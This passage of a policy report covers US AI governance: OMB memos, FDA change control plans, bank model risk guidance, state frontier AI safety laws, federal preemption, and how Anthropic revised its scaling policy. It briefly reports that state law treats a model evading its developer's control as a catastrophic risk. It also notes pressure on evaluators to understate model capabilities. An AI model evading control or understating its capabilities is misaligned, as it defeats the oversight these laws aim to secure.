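| Training for the people who run the system | Kept |
| Human oversight and power to intervene | Kept |
| Public notice in plain language | Dropped as a minimum practice |
| Checks for discrimination, before and during use | Dropped as a separate practice, though the impact assessment still covers civil rights |
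| Consultation with affected communities | Changed to feedback from users and the public, where appropriate |
| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Dropped as a separate practice |
| Human review and appeal | Kept |
| Choice to opt out of AI decisions | Dropped |

Most of the dropped practices involved telling people that a system was in use, letting them avoid it, or checking for discrimination. The remaining practices are closer to ordinary quality control, which an administration that wants agencies to use more AI has its own reasons to keep.

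In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress required OMB to give agencies guidance on AI and to update it every two years for a decade. Trump could therefore have OMB rewrite the memo, but he couldn't leave agencies without one. No statute required the Commerce Department to collect reports from frontier developers, and nothing replaced those reports after Trump revoked Order 14110.

The rewrite interrupted the requirements because M-25-21 gave agencies a year to put its minimum practices in place. A test that became compulsory in December 2024 stopped being compulsory four months later, in April 2025, and became compulsory again in April 2026.

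### How FDA approves changes to medical AI in advance

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States usually need new permission from the FDA before making a significant change. This is awkward for machine learning software, which companies can often improve by training it on more data. If every improvement needs a new application, hospitals may use an outdated version for months while a better one waits for review.

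FDA suggested a solution in a discussion paper in April 2019. A company would submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it expected to make and how it would test them. FDA would review this plan together with the original device, and the company could then make those changes without another FDA review. FDA warned that it might need new authority from Congress to carry out the idea fully.

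FDA tried change control plans before it had clear legal authority to approve them. In February 2020, it authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan included. Section 515C, which Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, lets FDA approve a plan as part of its review of a device. Later changes that are consistent with the plan don't need another application. The section applies to all devices, whether or not they contain software.

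Congress left the details to FDA, which published draft guidance on machine learning devices in April 2023 and the final version on December 4, 2024 (summarized in Ropes & Gray, 2024). A plan should have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

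The guidance itself is still nonbinding, as Ballard Spahr (2025) points out. But once FDA authorizes the plan, it becomes part of the device's description, and the company has to carry out updates exactly as the plan specifies.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The company's authorized plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new X-ray machine models. Before release, the retrained version must detect at least 94% of the collapsed lungs in a set of images the company has never used for training, with no more false alarms than before.

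The company adds images from two new machines, and the retrained software finds 95% of the cases with the same number of false alarms. The company can release this update if it follows the plan's other steps, such as those for labeling and cybersecurity. If the new version had found only 92%, the plan would not have covered it, even though the company had made the type of change that FDA approved.

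Now suppose the company wants the software to detect pneumonia as well. The plan doesn't mention pneumonia, so the company needs a new submission. The same is true if it replaces the whole model with a newer kind that finds 99% of collapsed lungs. This second update may be better for patients than the one FDA allowed, but the agency approved a method for retraining the old model, and it has no evidence yet about how the new one fails. A plan can speed up only those improvements that somebody thought of beforehand. (A later section discusses approval in advance as a design for AI safety law.)

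FDA has been able to revise the guidance without going back to Congress, because in Section 515C Congress approved a procedure without specifying a technology. The final version kept roughly the same types of permitted change as the draft, but *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that it covered AI in general, not just machine learning. It also gained a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is dated August 2025.

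The process still took more than five and a half years from the discussion paper to the final guidance, including two years after Congress acted.

### Bank guidance that examiners enforced

For fifteen years, American banks followed guidance on the risks of using models, though no statute or regulation required them to. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011, and bankers know it by the Fed's reference number, SR 11-7. It defined a model as any method that used statistics, economics or mathematics to turn data into estimates, such as a borrower's likelihood of default. This definition was broad enough to include many AI systems developed later.

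The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to have people with no stake in the outcome check each model, to review every model at least once a year, and to make their policies consistent with the document's "supervisory expectations." The Fed maintained that guidance letters like this one were not binding.

Banks still had good reason to treat the guidance as binding. Examiners from the Fed and the OCC visit banks regularly, and the largest banks have examiners assigned to them full time. An examiner who thinks a bank manages its models badly can tell it to fix the problem, and the regulator can take formal action if the bank's practices are unsafe. Few banks will want to argue with their examiners about the guidance's legal status.

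In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepted that the Fed's SR 11-7 guidance was nonbinding but found that it had a "substantial impact" on banks. The guidance therefore counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and the Fed should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. It nevertheless remained in use for another six and a half years.

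Regulators also applied SR 11-7 to AI. In a later review, GAO reported that officials at the banking agencies considered the guidance relevant to banks' use of AI, and that the OCC had issued 17 AI-related "matters requiring attention" since fiscal year 2020. These are formal notices that a bank must correct something. GAO doesn't say how many of the 17 concerned model risk, so it is unclear how many were due to SR 11-7. The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many had satisfactory practices, but some had classified their AI models as low risk, which meant less frequent checks.

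The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, called for the repeal of SR 11-7 in April 2025. *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'* reported that senior model risk managers at the banks disagreed and wanted consistent supervision. Their departments existed because of the guidance, so they had jobs to protect, but they also knew better than the lobbyists what the checks were catching.

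The Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The new text is shorter and much less specific. It does not require annual reviews or set fixed duties for boards of directors, and it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* adds in a footnote that regulators may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

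The new guidance covers older types of AI, such as a machine learning model that scores loan applications. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks are supposed to manage these systems under their general risk policies. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about them. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

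It is odd that the regulators updated a 2011 document partly because technology had changed, but excluded the technology that had changed the most. Their examiners still can't ignore it. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October 2026 the Fed and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Banks have less written guidance on what a good answer would be than they had on credit models in 2011.

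The federal banking agencies did not seek public comment before revising their model risk guidance, nor had they done so before adopting SR 11-7, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A model risk executive quoted in *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'* said "nobody knows what to do".

### Who could change the rules, and how fast

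| Instrument | Who could change it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | The companies | No formal end |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | The president | Under 15 months |
| OMB memo M-24-10 (March 2024) | OMB, which had to issue something in its place | About a year |
| June 2026 order | The president; officials can update the tests | Still in force |
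| Section 515C (December 2022) | Congress; FDA can revise the guidance | Almost four years so far |
| SR 11-7 (April 2011) | The bank regulators | Fifteen years |

Section 515C survived the change of administration, while Order 14110 ended on the new administration's first day. The simplest reading of this table is that rules last longer when Congress makes them, but the two are hard to compare because the FDA's change control plans save companies work and the order's reporting duty gave them more. A company that doesn't like change control plans can choose not to write one. Few people would have had a reason to lobby against section 515C even if an executive order had created it.

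SR 11-7 doesn't fit this reading. It lasted longer than anything else in the table with no statute behind it, probably because it became part of how examiners worked and how banks organized their staff. Then three agencies replaced it in a single day. It is also the clearest case of freezing here. Regulators added explanations over the years, but the core text stayed the same while banks went from spreadsheets to machine learning. A framework can evidently stop changing without being written into law.

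Congress protected only what it wrote into law. The 2020 act guaranteed agencies some guidance on AI, but it didn't stop OMB from dropping the right to opt out. Section 515C says only that FDA "may" approve change control plans, so a future FDA that distrusted them could stop approving new ones without a vote in Congress.

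## What did US frontier AI laws keep from the voluntary commitments, and what did they drop?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI companies to publish safety frameworks, but no act of Congress does. The state laws turned much of what companies had promised at Seoul in May 2024 into legal duties, and added penalties and incident-reporting deadlines. None of them includes the most demanding Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model if no precaution could make its risks acceptable.

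### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train, and to some fine-tuned versions (existing models retrained for a particular use). As CSIS describes the bill, developers would have had to have a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and report incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have placed legal duties on auditors and required operators of large computing clusters to verify their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome at the time.

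Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after strong opposition from the industry. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this is an argument for a broader law, but the one he signed a year later doesn't cover smaller models either, and it reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

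Newsom also commissioned a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to study the question. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. It gave the most weight to transparency, and CSIS notes that it also proposed evaluations by outside experts and protection for whistleblowers.

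### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill became law on September 29, 2025. National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. (CSIS puts this a year too late. January 2027 is when state agencies owe their first annual reports under the law.)

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies above the revenue threshold that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change,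 publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

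Smaller companies that train frontier models have fewer duties, which include reporting incidents. But the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore their duties.

The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for taking evidence of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

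"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
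- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Many separate small harms don't count, however large the total.

The statute requires a company to describe how it "approaches" outside assessment. That may be the most important word in the law, because a company could presumably comply by writing that it seldom uses outside assessment. Suppose two companies each find that a new model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. One has promised in its framework not to release such a model until outside testers have tried and failed to get that help from it. The other has promised only to use whatever safeguards it considers appropriate. If both release their models with the same filter, which no outsider has tested, only the first company has broken the law, because it didn't follow its own framework.

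The Seoul promise can therefore become enforceable in California if a company copies it into its own framework, but the state doesn't require any company to make that promise.

### The audit clause that came and went

Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, a month after the working group's report, and removed it before the final text, according to CSIS. A California Legislature floor analysis lists Assembly amendments on September 5, shortly before the bill reached the governor. The law still requires companies to disclose whether and how they use outside evaluators. The working group had wanted verification as well as trust, but SB 53 leaves most verification to employees willing to report problems and to the attorney general, who must learn of a problem before suing.

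This is a fairly clear case of dilution, since the same bill had the stronger clause in July and lacked it in September. The clause was dropped even though the bill's sponsors included advocacy groups that work on AI safety, such as Encode and the Secure AI Project. CSIS attributes the loss of such clauses to industry opposition.

Other changes instead widened the range of risks a company has to consider, which costs it much less than an annual outside audit. During drafting, the threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries, and SB 53 was the first of the state bills to count loss of control over a model as a catastrophic risk.

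### New York's law before and after the governor

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that summer that state bills had moved toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The text New York passed in June went further than the other bills in one respect, because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed too great a risk.

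Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment, introduced in January 2026 and signed in March, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". The final version omits the release ban, along with two provisions from the bill's initial draft, one requiring third-party evaluation and one protecting whistleblowers. California kept whistleblower protections in its law.

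The amendment also changed which companies the law covers. The earlier version included "distilled" models, which developers train on the output of a larger model, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks that provision was a response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. The final text drops it and uses California's revenue threshold.

New York kept or gained a few provisions that California lacks. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Dunne (2026) also mentions an oversight office. The amended definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, so it now includes loss of control and the lower casualty threshold. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

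CSIS suggests that SB 53 produced a "lock-in effect," meaning that once one state had a version industry could accept, bills elsewhere quickly moved toward it. The timing fits, and Newsom's signing statement called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But Hochul was also deciding in the month when a White House order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a copy of an existing law may have looked easier to defend.

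The release ban is the closest any state has come to enacting the Seoul promise. It was cut only after both houses of the state's legislature had passed it.

### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). MeriTalk SLG reports that the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

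Most of the Illinois law copies California's, including the framework's ten subjects and the definition of catastrophic risk, but its penalties follow New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, while CSIS lists 15 days. California's SB 53 already has the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors that the firm cites as stronger whistleblower protection added by Illinois.

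The audits are new. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage sets out how they would work. Each year, a large developer hires an outside firm with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can make it read them on the premises and forbid it to take notes. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

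DLA Piper (2026) quotes the enacted Illinois law as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks. The auditor checks whether the company has a framework that covers the ten subjects and whether it did what the framework says, while a model evaluator tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. In the earlier example, an auditor would catch the company that skipped its promised outside tests, but would probably pass the company that promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

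Audits still matter when the law requires a company to follow its own framework, because without one the attorney general has to learn about a broken promise from the company itself, an employee or an accident. CSIS worries that legal duties and possible penalties for evaluators could scare off the small research groups that do much of the evaluation work.

California and New York both considered requiring outside checks but dropped them. Illinois enacted them nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. So a weak first law does not stop a later legislature from adding to it, and may even help. Illinois legislators could take the definitions and most of the duties from laws that companies already accepted, which left one major issue to debate. Dunne describes the three statutes as an apparently coordinated set in which Illinois supplies the audit requirements.

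But the audit requirement is one addition to one law, and Illinois did not revive New York's release ban or SB 1047's shutdown requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI had endorsed the emerging state framework as the basis of a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The law may therefore mainly show that audits had become acceptable to a leading developer. The politics had also changed after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. Illinois legislators have shown that they can pass an audit requirement, but the audits and the framework duty itself do not start until January 2028, so it is too early to tell whether the audits change what companies do.

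### The laws beside the Seoul commitments

| Provision | Seoul commitments | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Promised | Required | Required | Required |
| Follow the framework | Promised | Required | Required | Required |
| Thresholds | Company sets the level at which a risk is intolerable | Company describes how it sets capability thresholds | As in California | As in California |
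| Hold back a model if its risks stay too high | Promised | No | No; in the June 2025 text | No |
| Protect model weights | Promised | Describe the practices used | As in California | As in California |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional, but the company must disclose them | As in California | Annual compliance audit |
| Explain changes to the framework | Promised, no deadline | Within 30 days | As in California | As in California |
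| Report serious incidents to the state | No | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | May 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |

The laws kept nearly every Seoul promise about process and made it binding, but they dropped the only promise in the table that could force a company to give up a product. They also added reports and penalties that a voluntary pledge could hardly have included.

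The row on thresholds shows a less obvious loss. At Seoul, companies agreed to state what level of risk they would find intolerable. SB 53 instead requires them to describe how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they then apply mitigations. A company can describe both fully without naming a risk it would refuse to take.

### Nine frameworks and their common elements

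CSIS compared more texts and reached a similar conclusion. It recorded which measures each of nine frameworks contained. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. The analysis runs through June 2026.

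Under all nine texts, a developer must have a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess its models' risks, and take steps to reduce them. Every text except Anthropic's proposal also includes security for model weights, and CSIS finds that omission surprising. The texts differ much more in which companies, models and harms they cover.

CSIS may well be right to call the widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator agreeable to stakeholders", but the comparison can't establish it. A measure counts as common only if all nine texts contain it, and two of them are undemanding documents that companies wrote or negotiated. The shared list could not have been more demanding than those two, even if every state had passed SB 1047. Counting measures also hides differences in strength, because "risk mitigation" counts as present whether a law requires effective safeguards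 or only a description of the company's approach to them.

The better evidence in the CSIS study is that the bills became more alike as they advanced, mostly by losing their most controversial parts. CSIS attributes this to the small number of people involved. The same few companies commented on every text, and some experts worked on several. Yoshua Bengio, for example, vocally supported SB 1047, reviewed the draft of the California report, and helped lead the drafting of the EU code.

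### Disclosure without a safety standard

Critics of SB 53 can point out that it doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. It requires developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, with almost no minimum standard. The legislature came close to admitting this in its findings, which state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act requires developers to be open about how much care they take, but it does not set the amount.

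That matters more because only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism, according to a 2025 index by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, which CSIS cites. Anthropic held back Mythos from general release, as the Seoul promise would suggest, but CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled it to.

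Defenders of the law reply that disclosure must come first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legislature writing a safety standard in 2025 would have had to choose tests and pass marks the field had not agreed on. Published frameworks, model reports and incident reports could show which practices work, and a later law could then require them. The Illinois audits are at least compatible with this argument, because an auditor needs a published framework to audit against.

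The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose the facts and leaves buyers to judge for themselves. An investor who ignores a bad disclosure loses their own money, but the victims of an engineered pathogen would mostly be people who had never used the model and couldn't protect themselves by reading its transparency report. Public companies also have their accounts audited, but only Illinois will require audits of AI developers.

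The evidence argument is stronger, but it depends on what the public and lawmakers get to see. Companies can redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security. California keeps incident reports and assessments of internal use out of its public records, and its annual summaries must be anonymous and aggregated. If few incidents meet the definition, those summaries will contain little information. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, so lawmakers could learn more than the public.

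Defenders' argument that the evidence isn't ready is also weaker against New York's abandoned ban than against SB 1047. Lawmakers can forbid unreasonable risks without choosing a test, much as negligence law has always done, and leave the details to regulators and courts. Companies would find such a rule less predictable than a duty to publish, which is a real drawback but a separate objection from the one about evidence.

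### How a federal law could turn a floor into a ceiling

So far, states have been free to add to each other's laws. Congress could end that through preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. A federal safety law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could keep requiring annual audits under a floor but not under a ceiling. A ceiling would also prevent other states from bringing back the release ban from New York's June 2025 text.

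Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025. The next serious attempt at preemption was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it combined a federal framework requirement with a three-year preemption of state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the framework requirements closely tracked those of the states. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The same article reported that the draft would leave the existing frontier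 laws in place, which seems to conflict with Roll Call's account and with CSIS's description of a preemption of state laws on AI development.

The sponsors rewrote the draft over seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to House committees on July 23. According to Capitol Releases, the new preemption clause covers only the catastrophic risks that the bill addresses, so states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft. But it does little to protect the state laws in this section, because they deal only with catastrophic risk.

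The bill includes independent third-party assessments, which California and New York do not require, so developers there could face a stricter law than they do now. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. If courts read the preemption clause to cover California's whistleblower rules, employees there would lose a protection that the bill does not replace.

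The state laws offer little resistance to federal preemption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois lets companies comply with a federal standard instead of its own only if that standard requires audits at least as strict, but Congress could still preempt the Illinois law without requiring such audits.

Supporters of preemption argue that one national rule is better than fifty state rules. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, contrasted the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, which discusses a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) also argued that a federal statute must preempt state laws because patchworks are costly and confusing. Companies seem to want a federal law too. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI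 had each published a blueprint for one by August.

The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier safety than for most AI policy. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a common template that has effectively become a national standard, with differences in agencies, audits and whistleblower rules. A company that meets the strictest version of each duty can use one compliance program in all three states. A federal ceiling would mostly prevent a fourth state law that requires more. Only Congress, or a federal agency it had authorized, could then add requirements.

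## How did companies change their safety frameworks once the law bound them to follow them?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a second document for legal purposes and keeping their older safety policy as a voluntary one. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the best-known promise in its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The law explains the second documents fairly well, but competition better explains why Anthropic dropped the promise.

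### What a fine does to a promise

Suppose a company is deciding what to promise about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It could promise only "appropriate safeguards", or outside testing before release, or no release until the testers have failed to get dangerous help from the model. A stricter promise is better for the company's reputation, but the company is more likely to break it when a rival is about to launch.

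The expected penalty is the chance that the company breaks its promise, times the chance that the state detects and proves the breach, times the fine. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and the last four columns show the value of the reputation minus the expected penalty.

| Promise | Reputation | Chance of breach | Chance of detection | No fine | $1M fine | $10M fine | $50M fine |
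|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate safeguards | 1 | 2% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Outside testing | 3 | 10% | 50% | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| No release until testers fail | 4 | 40% | 50% | 4.00 | 3.80 | 2.00 | −6.00 |

In this model, a high enough fine leads the company to weaken its promise. With no fine or a fine of $1 million, the company does best with the strictest promise. At $10 million, it does better to promise only outside testing. At $50 million, its best choice is to promise "appropriate safeguards", a phrase so vague that the company can hardly break the promise and the state can hardly prove that it did.

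Suppose the law also sets a floor by requiring outside testing, whatever the company's framework contains. A company that offers only "appropriate safeguards" would then be breaking the law in public, so breach and detection are both certain. With a $50 million fine, that choice is worth 1 − 50 = −49, and the testing promise, at 0.50, becomes the best of the three. The floor keeps the company from promising less than outside testing but gives it no reason to promise more.

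The company can also publish two documents, with the strictest promise in a voluntary policy and "appropriate safeguards" in the framework that the law binds it to follow. If the public gives it full credit for the voluntary promise and the state can't enforce that promise, the pair is worth 3.90 even with a $50 million fine. With the floor, the legal document would have to promise testing, and the pair would be worth 1.50, which is still better than any single document.

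The model makes fines look worse than they are in one respect, because it assumes the chance of breach is fixed. A company that faces a fine should also try harder to keep its promises, which is the purpose of the law.

SB 53's actual maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and in that column nothing changes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, enough to earn the maximum fine in about 26 minutes. If SB 53 changed what companies promise, the fine is unlikely to be the main reason. A public lawsuit in which prosecutors read internal documents would be a bigger threat. A second document also takes little work to write, so even a small legal risk could justify one.

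### Anthropic's two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an example. But in December 2025, it published a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Anthropic said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, even where the RSP "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

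Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023. The RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic was supposed to have each level in place before its models became dangerous enough to need it. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

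Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. The table compares it with the earlier policy and with the compliance framework.

| Subject | RSP through 2025 | RSP 3.0 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Written to satisfy SB 53 and other laws |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
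| When a model reaches a threshold | Have the matching safeguards or pause, with an exception if competitors go ahead | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3; stronger ones are mostly recommendations for the whole industry | Defines risk tiers, but attaches no binding safeguards, according to Gallagher |
| Security of model weights | ASL-3, then a stronger ASL-4 standard | ASL-3; the stronger standard is an industry recommendation | Describes how Anthropic protects weights |

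In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says of those industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." A footnote explains that the policy doesn't adopt any legal definition of catastrophic risk, and that Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary policy, the RSP. The framework's list closely follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the RSP dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer have expected those risks to lead to a catastrophe. Two months later, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, so it was being most cautious about cyberattacks, which its voluntary policy no longer listed.

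Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the RSP. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants stricter rules, so she isn't a neutral judge. But Anthropic's own summary mentions an "approach to mitigations" and no particular safeguard that a threshold would trigger, which is compatible with her description. This arrangement looks a lot like the two-document option in the model, with detailed commitments in the document that SB 53 doesn't enforce.

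RSP 3.0 is weaker in some ways, but it also adds commitments. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The new version requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports must cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it thought it was right to go ahead. An outside party checks each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, which is more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are clearly better and the cost is comparable.

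The old pause commitment was also less firm than many people thought. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which was a plausible scenario by 2026.

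### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues in the policy that if it paused to build safeguards while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 adds that the company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade governments to act. Anthropic also complains of an "anti-regulatory political climate", and says that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It cites a report by the research organization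 RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started around February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. His first reason was that the old policy had design flaws, including that it distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very costly slowdown, and Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls because of that pressure.

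Karnofsky also wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had believed that loosening it later would be dishonorable. This is close to what the incentive model predicts. He was writing about reputation, not fines, but a law that punishes broken promises gives a policy's author the same reason to be careful.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They would rather a company admit its limits than retain a commitment it won't follow. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent in return.

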